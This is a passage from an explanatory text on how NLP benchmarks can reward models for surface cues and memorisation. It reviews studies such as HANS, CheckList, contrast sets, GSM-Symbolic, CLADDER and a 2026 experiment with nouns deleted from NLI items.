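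BERT had the grammar it needed. Earlier research had found that it was good at matching verbs to their subjects, which is hard to do without distinguishing subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think it more likely that training on MNLI did too little to make the model use this information. Even the 261 items that contradict the overlap rule are weak evidence against it, since 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis. A model could handle those with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever it finds that pattern.

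To test this explanation, they added 30,000 new items like those in HANS to the training set and retrained BERT. It now scored close to 100% on every part of HANS, while its score on MNLI's test set rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%. Someone who had only the MNLI scores would have judged the two versions almost identical, although retraining had taken BERT from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding when the overlap rule gave the wrong answer.

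The extra training probably replaced one of BERT's shortcuts with another. McCoy and colleagues tested the model on kinds of sentence they had left out of the additional items. It did well on some, such as sentences beginning with "probably", but its accuracy fell from 100% to zero on passives like "The authors were supported by the tourists", which entails "The tourists supported the authors". The additional items still included passives that didn't entail the hypothesis, so the model had probably learned that passives never do.

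### Niven and Kao on argument comprehension

In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) studied a task in which a model reads a claim and a reason, then picks which of two assumptions, or warrants, connects them. In one example, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do.

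BERT's best score in 20 training runs was 77%, three points below the average for people without training in the task. Niven and Kao were surprised, because the task seems to require knowledge that the texts don't supply, such as what a search engine is. They retrained BERT with only the two warrants, which left no argument to understand, and its best score was still 71%. Adding the reason raised it to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%.

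The word "not" was the strongest cue Niven and Kao found. It occurred in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of all items, and that warrant was the right one 61% of the time. A program that used this cue and guessed on the remaining items would score about 57% on the whole dataset, but only about 52% on the test set, where the cue is weaker. So BERT must have combined "not" with other cues to reach 71%, and Niven and Kao noticed that it depended on "not" less than simpler models did.

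They then copied every test item and negated the claim in the copy. If Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the warrant that all other search engines redirect to it becomes the right one. Each warrant is now correct once and wrong once, so its wording alone can't be used to find the right answer. A model that ignores the claim will pick the same warrant both times and score exactly 50%. BERT averaged 50% on this version, and its best run reached 53%.

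Niven and Kao concluded that BERT had learned nothing about argument comprehension. The mirrored test is good evidence for that conclusion about these copies of BERT, which were fine-tuned on only 1,210 items. The original comparison with people already made BERT look better than it typically was, because the 77% was the best of 20 runs and the median was 71%.

*The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017), which introduced the task, came close to discovering this. It reports that models did no better than guessing after mirrored items were added to the training set, and it takes this as a sign that nobody could solve the task just by looking at the words. But mirroring the training set had removed the cues that models could learn from, while the ordinary training and test sets still had them.

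### Surrogate models and the protein study

All these tests require researchers to remove or reverse a suspected cue. Elangovan and colleagues tried a different method on BioBERT, the model that looked for reports of one protein attaching a phosphate group to another. The share of its findings that were correct had fallen from 62.5% on the test set (15 of 24) to 20% in new abstracts (6 of 30). The samples are small, but the fall is probably not due to chance, since the 95% Wilson intervals (43% to 79% and 10% to 37%) do not overlap.

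To find out what BioBERT had relied on, they trained surrogate models, which are simple programs that try to imitate a complex one. If a surrogate that uses only surface features can reproduce BioBERT's answers, they reason, there is no evidence that BioBERT learned anything deeper. The first surrogate used common words alone. The second was a small decision tree, a sequence of at most four yes/no questions, and it combined the first one's output with features such as these:

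- how much of the text consists of the two protein names
- the length of the shortest stretch that contains both names and a trigger word such as "interacts"
- the share of sentences in which both names appear

They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two sets of answers agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Plain percentages would mislead here because real cases are rare. A program that always answered "no" would agree with the true labels on 87.5% of the test items, but its kappa would be 0.

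| What the surrogate tried to reproduce | Words only | Words and other features |
|---|---|---|
| True labels, test set | 0.26 | 0.55 |
| BioBERT's predictions, test set | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| BioBERT's predictions, new abstracts | 0.77 | 0.85 |

The first two rows are the most informative because they show that the surrogate matched BioBERT's predictions more closely than it matched the true labels. If BioBERT had always been right, the two matches would have been equal. The difference suggests that BioBERT used features like distance more than the facts justify.

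Other explanations are possible, though. BioBERT marked only 24 items on a test set with 44 real cases. A model that reports only the plainest statements would mostly pick sentences in which the names are close together, and it would be easy to imitate even if it never used distance. Elangovan and colleagues also chose the features after examining BioBERT's predictions, which made a good fit more likely. The figure of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the new abstracts included only BioBERT's high-confidence predictions, which may be easier to imitate, and the surrogate that used only words already reached 0.77 on them.

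On a second dataset, ChemProt, which covers relations between proteins and chemicals, the extra features made almost no difference. On the test set, kappa with the true labels was 0.48 with or without these features, and kappa with BioBERT's predictions rose only from 0.50 to 0.51. On SNLI, a surrogate that used known artefacts, such as hypothesis length and the presence of negation, reached a kappa of only 0.34 with BERT's predictions and 0.33 with the true labels.

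These low figures do not rule out shortcuts. Elangovan and colleagues point out that a simple surrogate can find only a few dominant patterns, and only if researchers have already thought of them. High figures would not prove that a model relies on shortcuts either, because correlation does not necessarily imply causation. Elangovan and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that showing that a shortcut caused a high score would take further tests, which are difficult to design.

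One test for shortcut learning is to remove the suspected cue from an item, keep the item's meaning, and see whether the model's answer changes. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automated this test for BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, using language models to suggest possible cues and rewrite items without them. The word "never" makes the odds of a contradiction in MNLI 2.86 times as high, but that doesn't show that a model uses the word. Of ten cues with a statistical link to a label, BERT depended on nine and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, the method found no cue that the models depended on. Artefacts in a dataset are therefore only possible shortcuts, and different models may use different ones.

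### When a link counts as spurious

Nearly everyone agrees that the email signature is a spurious cue, but people disagree about the word "amazing" in a film review. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in a test of language understanding, no single word should carry any information about the label. With two labels, half of the reviews that contain "amazing" should be unfavourable. A competent reader knows that the word can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, and judges it in context. If a model can score points from the word alone, the test partly measures how often reviewers use it.

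They also explain why real datasets don't meet this standard. Suppose a writer starts with equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews containing "amazing", but rejects a share *r* of the unfavourable ones because they sound odd. The favourable share of the remaining reviews will be 1 / (2 − *r*), or 67% if the writer rejects half of the unfavourable ones. This share doesn't depend on the number of reviews, so collecting more from the same writers won't remove the bias.

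It does make the bias easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues calculated *z* for every word in SNLI with the formula used above for "not", and applied a Bonferroni correction for 28,000 words. At their 1% level, a word needs a *z* of about 5. A word that occurs 30 times reaches that threshold only if at least 76% of those items share a label, but for a word that occurs 3,000 times, 38% is enough. A great many words reached it, including ordinary ones like "for" and "to", which are slightly more common in neutral items.

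Gardner and colleagues tested whether such weak links affect models by taking a model trained on SNLI and giving it one word at a time. The model assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when the word was strongly linked to it than when the word was weakly linked. For another model on RTE, a smaller entailment dataset, the difference was only 2 points. These results show that models learn the links. They don't measure how many answers the links change on real items, because a one-word input is so unlike a real item.

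There are good objections to this standard. Gardner and colleagues concede that "amazing" is a useful cue for anyone who simply wants to classify reviews, and that the choice of which features count as simple is somewhat arbitrary. A third objection is that some words reliably indicate the right answer because of how the language works. One of the paper's tasks is to decide whether a phrase belongs to the verb or to the noun before it, as in "ate spaghetti with forks" and "ate spaghetti with meatballs". After "have" and a noun, a phrase with "of" nearly always belongs to the noun, and Gardner and colleagues don't count this as an artefact. If some single-word links are legitimate, the rule that all of them are spurious can't be quite right.

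Data that meet the standard are also difficult to produce. Deleting the items whose label a cue predicts correctly can create a new cue. In the 100-item example, removing all 24 contradictions that contain "not" leaves six items with the word, none of them a contradiction, so "not" now rules out contradiction. Gururangan and colleagues warn of this, and add that the easy items include real inferences, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". They suggest balancing the artefacts across the labels instead.

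In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022), Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing can't succeed either, because too little of it leaves spurious correlations in the data and too much removes meaningful ones. Balancing every single word still leaves pairs of words unbalanced, and a vocabulary of 28,000 words has about 392 million pairs. Some pairs will be accidental cues, while others, such as "not good", carry meaning that a model should learn. Balancing longer and longer combinations would eventually balance whole sentences and leave nothing to predict the label from. Schwartz and Stanovsky also observe that researchers use the term "spurious correlation" in several inconsistent ways.

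Much of the disagreement goes away if a link is called spurious only in relation to a particular claim. A program that relies on the word "amazing" can fairly be said to sort film reviews, but its success is poor evidence that it understands them. The strict standard therefore suits test sets meant to provide evidence of understanding, and there is less reason to apply it to training data. Even a test set doesn't have to be free of every link. Niven and Kao balanced only the wording of the warrants, which was enough to show that BERT was ignoring the claims.

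## Matched pairs and other controls that test why a model scored well

Niven and Kao reversed each claim, checked whether BERT's choice changed, and discovered that BERT was not using the claims. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* proposes making this kind of experiment part of test scoring, and takes the method from drug trials.

In a randomised trial with a placebo (a dummy treatment), patients are assigned at random to get either the drug or the placebo. Apart from the drug, the two groups differ only by chance, so if the patients who get the drug do better by more than chance would explain, the drug must be the reason. Researchers who can't assign treatments at random often use matching, comparing each treated patient with an untreated one who is as similar as possible.

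Elangovan and colleagues suggest pairing each test item with an altered version as its control, and giving a model credit only if it answers both correctly. In one respect this works better than a drug trial, which has to compare different people because nobody can both take a drug and not take it. A model can answer each version of an item without having seen the other.

Their example has three pairs of sentences, and the model has to judge the sentiment of each sentence:

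| Original | Answer | Altered twin | Answer | Credit for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The movie is good. | Wrong | The movie is bad. | Right | 0 |
| The flower is pretty. | Right | The flowers are pretty. | Wrong | 0 |
| Tom did a great job. | Right | Jack did a great job. | Right | 1 |

The model gets four of the six sentences right (67%) but only one of the three pairs (33%). Elangovan and colleagues present the 33% as the score of a model that relies on spurious factors.

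### What a low pair score means

Pair scores are lower mainly because the model has to be right twice. Someone who guesses among three labels gets a third of single items right but only a ninth of pairs. A model that gets 90% of the originals and 90% of the twins right, with independent errors, scores 81% on pairs, whether or not it uses a shortcut. Even the three-pair example fits random error. Two errors can fall among six sentences in 15 ways, 12 of which put them in different pairs, so a model that made two errors at random would get the same score four times out of five.

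A more informative comparison is between the measured pair score and the one that independent errors would produce. If a model gets a share *a* of the originals right, a share *b* of the twins, and a share *c* of the pairs, the quantity to examine is

*c* − *ab*

If every edit changes the right answer, a model whose answers are unaffected by the edits never gets both versions right, so its pair score, *c*, is 0. With two labels, it could still get half of the originals and half of the twins right, and independent errors would then give a pair score, *ab*, of 25%. A pair score far below *ab* is therefore a sign that the model's answers did not depend on what the testers changed.

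A confusing passage tends to make both answers wrong, which pushes *c* above *ab* and can hide a shortcut. A shortcut is also hard to detect when accuracy is high, because *c* can't fall far below *ab*. If *a* and *b* are both 90%, independent errors would give a *c* of 81%, and the lowest possible *c* is 80%.

Edits that don't change the right answer, such as replacing Tom with Jack, need a different comparison. A model that ignores the name will get both versions right or both wrong, so *c* should be close to *a*. If *c* is much lower, the name affected the answers. If the model's output is partly random, testers should also run the original item twice to measure how often the answer changes without an edit.

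### Contrast sets

A year before *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues had researchers make small edits to test items from ten datasets, usually to change the right answer (*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, 2020). A contrast set is a group of such edits to one original item. The editors knew the datasets well, and in most cases had created them. They worked without seeing a model's answers, so that the items would not reflect one model's weaknesses. For most datasets, an edit took one to three minutes.

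One of the ten tasks is parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase "with local US commanders" belongs to "talks". The editors changed that phrase to "with great urgency", which belongs to "demanded".

Models did worse on the altered items of all ten datasets, by 4.6 to 25.7 points. Five of the datasets have exactly one altered item for each original, so we can apply the comparison above (all figures are percentages):

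| Dataset | Task | Originals right (*a*) | Altered items right (*b*) | Both right if errors are independent (*ab*) | Both right, measured (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Judging whether a film review is favourable | 93.8 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 77.8 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Deciding whether a statement supports a claim or opposes it | 90.3 | 85.7 | 77.4 | 78.8 |
| ROPES | Applying what a passage explains to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 15.5 | 17.6 |
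| MC-TACO | Common sense about time, such as how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| UD English | Parsing | 64.7 | 46.0 | 29.8 | 17.3 |

The figures for the originals may include items that nobody edited, so small gaps between the last two columns mean little. Only the parser has a large gap. If its errors on the two sentences in a pair were independent, it would have got both right in about 45 of the 150 pairs, but it did so in only 26. This supports Gardner and colleagues' explanation that the parser relies on the words "demanded talks with" and hardly ever changes its answer when the rest of the phrase changes. The lowest pair score, 8.0% on MC-TACO, isn't evidence of a similar problem. That model did very badly on the altered items, but the pair score doesn't show why.

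Altered items may be harder than the originals. To check, Gardner and colleagues answered some of the items from four datasets themselves, skipping any they had written. On ROPES, they scored 3.0 points lower on the altered items than on the originals, while the model scored 15.2 points lower, so difficulty explains little of the model's drop. On Quoref, which asks who or what an expression in a passage refers to, they dropped 6.8 points and the model dropped 15.1, so harder items could account for nearly half of the model's drop.

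Gardner and colleagues also concede that contrast sets have only "negative predictive power". Failing one can show that a model lacks an ability, but a model that passes might still fail on an edit nobody thought of.

### Testing one skill at a time

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced CheckList, a method borrowed from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. The testers list the skills that a task requires, such as handling negation, and write up to three kinds of test for each:

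- A minimum functionality test has many simple items, usually generated from a template. "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight" come from the same one.
- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the answer, such as replacing one city with another.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline, for instance, should not make its sentiment more positive.

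Invariance and directional tests don't need correct labels, so testers can run them on ordinary tweets.

A BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews correctly classified 91.5% of the benchmark reviews that contain a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't". Microsoft's and Amazon's commercial sentiment services failed on all of these sentences, and Google's failed on 90.4%. The benchmark score may have been higher because a review with a negation usually has other words that show whether the reviewer liked the film. RoBERTa failed on only 7.2% of the sentences, so the test was possible for models of that kind.

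Swapping words in a test item while keeping its grammar the same can show what caused a model's answer. Ribeiro and colleagues gave a BERT model trained on SQuAD texts such as "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked it who the doctor was. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time. When they swapped the names, it wrongly chose the woman only 3.2% of the time. Replacing "doctor" with "secretary" reversed the bias, and the model wrongly chose the woman in 60.5% of cases and the man in 4.0%. The grammar was the same throughout, so the difference must come from what the model associates with the names and jobs.

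It also helps to test a skill on examples that require opposite answers. RoBERTa, trained to recognise questions with the same meaning, classified 98.6% of pairs like "Does Anna love Benjamin?" and "Is Benjamin loved by Anna?" as different. It also classified all pairs like "Does Danielle support Alyssa?" and "Is Danielle supported by Alyssa?" as the same, so a habit of answering "different" can't explain the first result.

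Some failures occur because the model was never trained to do what is being tested. BERT failed on 94.6% of plainly neutral sentences, such as "The company is Australian". The testers counted its answer as neutral if it gave "favourable" a probability between one third and two thirds. But BERT had been trained on reviews with only two labels, favourable and unfavourable, so nothing had taught it to give neutral sentences a probability in that range.

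### Tests written against a current model

A model that relies on a shortcut makes mistakes, and people who can see its answers can look for those mistakes. *Dynabench* (2021) introduced a website where people write test items meant to fool the best current models, over several rounds. ANLI, on which RoBERTa scored below chance, was built with the same method.

Bowman and Dahl object that a test built from one model's mistakes rewards other models for being different from that model rather than for being better. Suppose two models each get 90% of ordinary items right and make unrelated mistakes. On a test of only the first model's mistakes, the first scores 0 and the second about 90%. Developers could exploit this by pretraining a new model on entirely different text, so that its mistakes overlap less with the old model's. The test also leaves out skills that the old model has mastered, so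 a new model could lack them without scoring lower.

Bowman and Dahl's objection is convincing for rankings, and they accept that occasional contests to fool models could usefully supplement an ordinary benchmark. Items written to fool a particular model can still reveal how it fails. But because people selected these items for the model's failure on them, only follow-up tests with matched items can identify the cause.

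### New numbers in old problems

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of GSM8K's school arithmetic problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A model that has learned the method should solve every version about equally well, while one that remembers the published problem should do best on the original.

Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original questions than the middle of their range on the new versions. Scores stayed closer to the original when only the names changed than when the numbers did. Mirzadeh and colleagues kept the new numbers in similar ranges and checked that the models' arithmetic held up, so harder calculations probably don't explain the difference. The models whose scores fell most, such as Gemma2-9B and Phi-3, had plausibly memorized the original questions. The drop was negligible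 for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also emphasized how much scores varied among the 50 sets of 100 problems. Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and Phi-3.5-mini's about 15. This variation is weaker evidence. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each problem, its score on 100 problems has a standard error of 4 points, and the best of 50 sets will typically beat the worst by about 18. The spread would be smaller if the model always solved some problems and never solved others, but ordinary unreliability could still produce a gap of 12 or 15 points. The scores of a pupil who understands the method but makes careless slips would also vary from set to set.

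GSM-NoOp, a further test, adds a remark that sounds relevant but has no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and 88 on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Every model tested did worse with such remarks, and Phi-3-mini's accuracy dropped by over 65%. Showing models eight solved versions of the same problem, without the remark, generally didn't help.

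Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and are not capable of genuine logical reasoning. The kiwi mistake is consistent with this, but GPT-4o's steady score on the changed numbers is harder to explain that way. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current ones would do.

### Removing a cue or part of the model

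All these controls depend on people guessing which change would be revealing. In UNMASK, Ravuru and Srivastava's automated cue-removal test, a language model proposes the cues instead. It writes each suspected cue as a short yes/no program, such as one that checks for "never" in the hypothesis, and statistical tests identify the cues that are associated with a label. Items are then rewritten to remove the cue, and a model from another company checks that the relation between the sentences is unchanged. A cue's measured effect is the drop in the tested model's probability for the label after the rewrite.

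Models did not always use the strongest statistical link. The odds of a contradiction are ten times as high when the premise contains "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contains "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor RoBERTa depended on this pattern. The method has trouble isolating single cues because the rewrite removes all the cues in an item together, so the measured effect is an upper limit for each one.

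Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, altered the model instead of the text. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each of ten abilities, such as deduction or recall of facts.
2. For each ability, estimate how much every parameter matters to those questions, by multiplying its value by the rate at which the loss changes with it.
3. Set the most important 1% or so to zero, leaving the layers that link words to one another untouched.
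4. Run the damaged model on a benchmark. If accuracy falls from *P* to *P*′, the ability's impact is (*P* − *P*′) / (*P* − chance).

LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, depended more on the parameters for time and everyday causes than on those for deduction. This result relies on the procedure really switching abilities off, which is doubtful. With its "quantitative reasoning" parameters set to zero, Llama 3.1 still solved 74.2% of GSM8k's arithmetic problems, compared with 77.3% before, an impact of only 0.04. It must have kept most of its arithmetic ability, and it could also have kept most of its deductive ability when the deduction parameters were zeroed. When Kim and colleagues let the procedure zero parameters in every layer, the GSM8k score fell to 9.0%, but the model also began producing repetitive, incoherent text. They tested only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger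 ones may behave differently.

### How a control can fail

An edit can change the right answer by accident, or fail to change it when it should. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 of their accepted rewrites and found that 94 kept the correct label. In the other six, a model might have been right to change its answer, but the method would have counted the change as a sign of a shortcut. Under pair scoring, a perfect model could score at most 94% if six in every hundred pairs contained a mislabeled edit.

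The altered item may also be unnatural. Numbers in school problems are nearly always there for a reason, so even a careful reader might wonder whether the small kiwis are supposed to count. Gardner and colleagues had people answer the altered items too. This works for both faults, because people would lose points on items that are odd or have the wrong official answer.

However, human scores do not show whether the edits introduced new cues, because people can answer correctly without noticing them. Editors have habits, as SNLI's annotators did. If they usually make a favourable review unfavourable by adding "not", a model trained on such edits can learn to rely on that word. Gardner and colleagues therefore did not provide contrast sets for training.

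Computer-generated tests can have the same problem. CLADDER, released in 2023, is a program that writes yes/no questions about cause and effect and calculates the answers. Each question describes which things influence which, gives some probabilities, and asks, for example, whether doing one thing would make another more likely. Testers can generate new questions that models can't have memorised. When CLADDER's developers replaced the nouns with nonsense words, scores hardly changed.

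*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) examined the program and found cues throughout. Many questions about the effect of an action can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". For one of the ten question types, the answer depends only on whether the question contains "not". A random forest, a simple classifier built from many decision trees, got 87% right from surface features such as the length of the question and whether it contained certain phrases. The best language model, GPT-5.5, scored 94.7%.

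In their own controls, Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and the description of what influences what, which formal causal reasoning requires. The scores of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. After the researchers also deleted the probabilities, nobody could have calculated the answers, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers conclude that the models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

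Like hypothesis-only tests, these deletions do not show that a model ignores the deleted information when it is present. A competent reasoner who had to answer without the description would probably also compare the two probabilities, and would usually be right. We also shouldn't expect exactly 50% accuracy when the remaining text still contains cues. GPT-5.2 improved from 76.3% to 91.7% when it could reason before answering, which would be surprising if it only looked for surface patterns.

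A smaller deletion lowers the models' accuracy more. When "hard" was removed from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2 dropped from 100% correct over a hundred runs to about 0%, although the word doesn't affect the answer.

As a final check, Clarke and colleagues tried CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another team, and every leading model scored close to 50%. This could mean that the models' skill was specific to CLADDER. But the test used a "one-word prompt", which may have held the models back. The random forest, which used surface features, also scored 79.1%, so CounterBench is not a clean control either.

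The study gives good reason not to treat a high CLADDER score as evidence of causal reasoning, but it doesn't prove that the models can't reason about causes. Clarke and colleagues recommend keeping such generators secret. Where that isn't practical, they want testers to train a simple classifier on the public questions and report its score (87% for CLADDER) as a baseline.

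## Whether current language models rely on shortcuts or on memory

Clarke and colleagues suspected that leading models had learned CLADDER's patterns from copies of its questions. A model can gain from a public benchmark either by remembering particular items or by learning cues that also work on items it has never seen.

In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Aarne Talman and Stergios Chatzikyriakidis tried to separate the use of shortcuts from the use of memory in natural language inference (NLI). They tested eight language models alongside older fine-tuned ones such as RoBERTa.

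### NLI items without their nouns

When researchers deleted every noun from MNLI's items, RoBERTa's accuracy fell only from 87.8% to 72.8%, even though people found many of the remaining texts difficult or impossible to label.

In an invented item, the premise is "The committee approved the budget in March" and the hypothesis is "The committee never approved a budget". Without nouns, these become "The approved the in" and "The never approved a". A model might still answer "contradiction", either because it saw the whole item in pretraining and recognises what is left, or because hypotheses with "never" usually have that label.

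The two explanations predict different results. If models rely on memory, they should do best on items that appeared in their pretraining data and on the benchmarks most likely to have leaked. If they rely on shortcuts, they should do best on items that a program can solve from the hypothesis alone, whether or not those items were in the pretraining data, and they should lose this advantage when the cue words are deleted.

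To compare models that start from different scores, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis calculate how much of its above-chance performance each one retains:

*R* = 100 × (*s*(pert) − *c*) / (*s*(clean) − *c*)

Here *s*(clean) is the score on unaltered items, *s*(pert) the score on altered ("perturbed") items, and *c* the chance level. For RoBERTa on MNLI, *R* is 100 × (72.8 − 33.3) / (87.8 − 33.3), or 72%. *R* is 100% if the model's score doesn't drop on the altered items, and 0% if it drops to chance.

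Deleting words also makes models favour a single label. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same label to 52% of intact MNLI items and to 87% of those without nouns. Its scores for the three labels still carried some information, but the same label nearly always scored highest. Where these scores were available, the researchers therefore subtracted each label's average score over all items before picking the label with the highest result. DeepSeek retained 49% of its above-chance performance with this correction and 22% without it.

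The table gives accuracy on intact items and the share retained without nouns. The ANLI figures are averages over its three rounds.

| Model | MNLI accuracy | MNLI retained | ANLI accuracy | ANLI retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72% | 56.1% | 24% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70% | 61.6% | 19% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68% | 51.4% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63% | 75.2% | 29% |
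| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56% | 71.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49% | 57.7% | 25% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47% | 55.6% | 25% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36% | 63.6% | 23% |
| Grok 4.7 (reasons first) | 71.8% | 43% | 77.9% | 38% |

The models that answer directly kept 36 to 72% of their lead over chance on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on ANLI. Mistral's 36% may be too low, because no label scores were available to correct it. Weakness on ANLI doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen3.8 got 75.2% of the intact ANLI items right and still lost most of its lead. Size made little difference. The two Olmo models were trained on the same data, and the 32-billion-parameter model kept about as much on MNLI as the 7-billion-parameter one.

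Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, is the exception. Its MNLI figure is within the range of the others, but it kept more of its score on ANLI than they did. Perhaps it could work out some of the missing words from the rest of the passage. But this is one model, tested on the first 400 items of each task and scored without the correction. Sampling error alone could move its MNLI figure by about 12 points either way.

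### Searching for signs of memory

MNLI has been public since 2017, so it could easily have been in the models' pretraining data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used three methods to look for signs of this, and none of them singled out MNLI.

They hid one word of each item and asked Qwen3.8 to supply it. At first it supplied the exact word in 43 to 70% of sentence pairs, but mostly by copying it from the other sentence. When they hid only words that appeared nowhere else in the item, it got 29% right on MNLI and 27 to 34% on the three rounds of ANLI. A likelihood test related to Min-K% gave Olmo 3 32B its highest scores on the first two rounds of ANLI. They also searched Olmo's public pretraining text for runs of thirteen words from the items, and found matches for 72% of the premises from ANLI's first round and 71% from its second, but only 21% of MNLI's.

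The first two rounds of ANLI use passages from Wikipedia, which probably explains the high figures. Olmo's training data therefore included more of ANLI's source text than of MNLI's, yet Olmo kept far less of its performance on ANLI.

They also compared items within each benchmark to see whether those with a premise in the pretraining text held up better than the rest, using four models, four test sets and five kinds of deletion or shuffling. Seven of the 80 differences were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about four. The differences went in both directions and averaged less than a point.

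This is fairly good evidence against memory as the main explanation, but it is incomplete. To recall an answer, a model would need to have seen the hypothesis and the label as well as the premise. The search found only 1 to 4% of the longer hypotheses, too few to analyse separately. It also covered the text used for Olmo 2, because the index for Olmo 3 wasn't ready, and it could find only exact copies. Spiesberger and colleagues had shown that such a search can miss many reworded copies.

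### Looking for the cues

To test the shortcut explanation, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 54.3% of MNLI's items correctly, and they called those items easy and the rest hard. When the nouns were removed, scores fell less on the easy items than on the hard ones. The difference was 7.5 points for the larger Olmo model, 4.0 points for the smaller one and 2.0 points for Qwen3.8.

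Then they deleted everything except nouns and verbs. The invented item becomes "committee approved budget March" and "committee approved budget", which looks like an entailment. The easy items lost more than the hard ones, by 2.3 to 4.4 points for the same three models. The shortcut explanation predicts this reversal, but a careful reader who saw only the remaining words would make the same mistake, because "never" changes the meaning as well as being a clue to the label. The evidence for a shortcut therefore depends on both results together, since performance on the easy items holds up when the words that carry the content are removed but not when the small words are.

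Adverbs, which include "not" and "never", show a similar pattern. With only the adverbs deleted, the four models with public weights (Qwen3.8, Muse Glimmer and the two Olmo models) kept 73 to 77% on MNLI and 82 to 84% on ANLI. On ANLI, deleting nouns hurt them much more.

The other models fit this pattern less well. On MNLI, Mistral and Grok showed no reliable difference between easy and hard items, and DeepSeek showed one only when the premise was missing entirely. When the nouns were removed, GPT-4o lost 9.2 points *more* on easy items than on hard ones. These models run on outside companies' servers and their training data are private, so they may have memorized MNLI itself. They may also use cues that the classifier can't detect, such as the word overlap that McCoy and colleagues studied.

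### Items that no model had seen

New items avoid the question of what was in the training data. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis took premises from Wikipedia pages written after September 1, 2026, and had two language models that were not being tested write the hypotheses. These models wrote some hypotheses using MNLI's original instructions and examples, and others using instructions that ruled out the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items without seeing the intended answers, and the researchers kept only the items where the volunteers' labels matched the intended label.

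This left 168 items in MNLI's style and 148 without its cues. Another 52 pairs, taken from successive versions of new Wikipedia articles, brought the total to 368. The new items in MNLI's style also had its cues. Of their contradictions, 39% contained a negation word, and the classifier trained on MNLI's hypotheses labeled 65.5% of the items correctly without the premise, more than on MNLI itself. It labeled 41.9% of the items without cues correctly.

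If memory had kept the models' scores up on MNLI, the advantage should have disappeared on these items. It remained. The table shows the range of above-chance performance that the models kept:

| What the researchers deleted | New items in MNLI's style | New items without its cues |
|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 50–75% | 37–57% |
| Everything except nouns and verbs | 42–59% | 62–74% |

All eight models kept more of their score on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were removed. On the second test, which Grok did not take, the order reversed for all seven remaining models. Removing the nouns from the MNLI-style items lowered scores by 11 to 28 points less on items the classifier could solve than on the others, and the difference was significant for seven of the eight models. So the models that had shown no such effect on MNLI could use the same cues on new items.

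The samples are small, and agreement among eight models is weaker evidence than it seems because they all answered the same items. With nouns removed, DeepSeek's scores on the two styles differed by only 4 points. The hypotheses without cues are also longer, so the styles differ in more than their cues. The reversal is the most persuasive part of the result because, if those hypotheses were simply more fragile, both kinds of deletion should have reduced performance on them more.

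A prompted model may have learned cues such as the link between "never" and contradiction from MNLI's public training examples, or from ordinary English, where people often contradict a claim by denying it. Testing on new items rules out memory of those particular items, but not training on thousands of similar ones. If a model has had such training, exposure and shortcuts are parts of the same explanation.

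### Whether the models need the cues

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis don't claim that the models need shortcuts to do NLI, and their results count against it. On the intact new items without MNLI's cues, every model scored between 93 and 98%. A program that used only those cues would do little better than the classifier's 41.9%.

On MNLI, a model that draws the inference can score about the same as one that follows the cues, and a model may do some of both. The researchers conclude that a benchmark score "neither confirms nor refutes understanding". The tests with deleted words mostly show which explanations for a score a benchmark fails to rule out.

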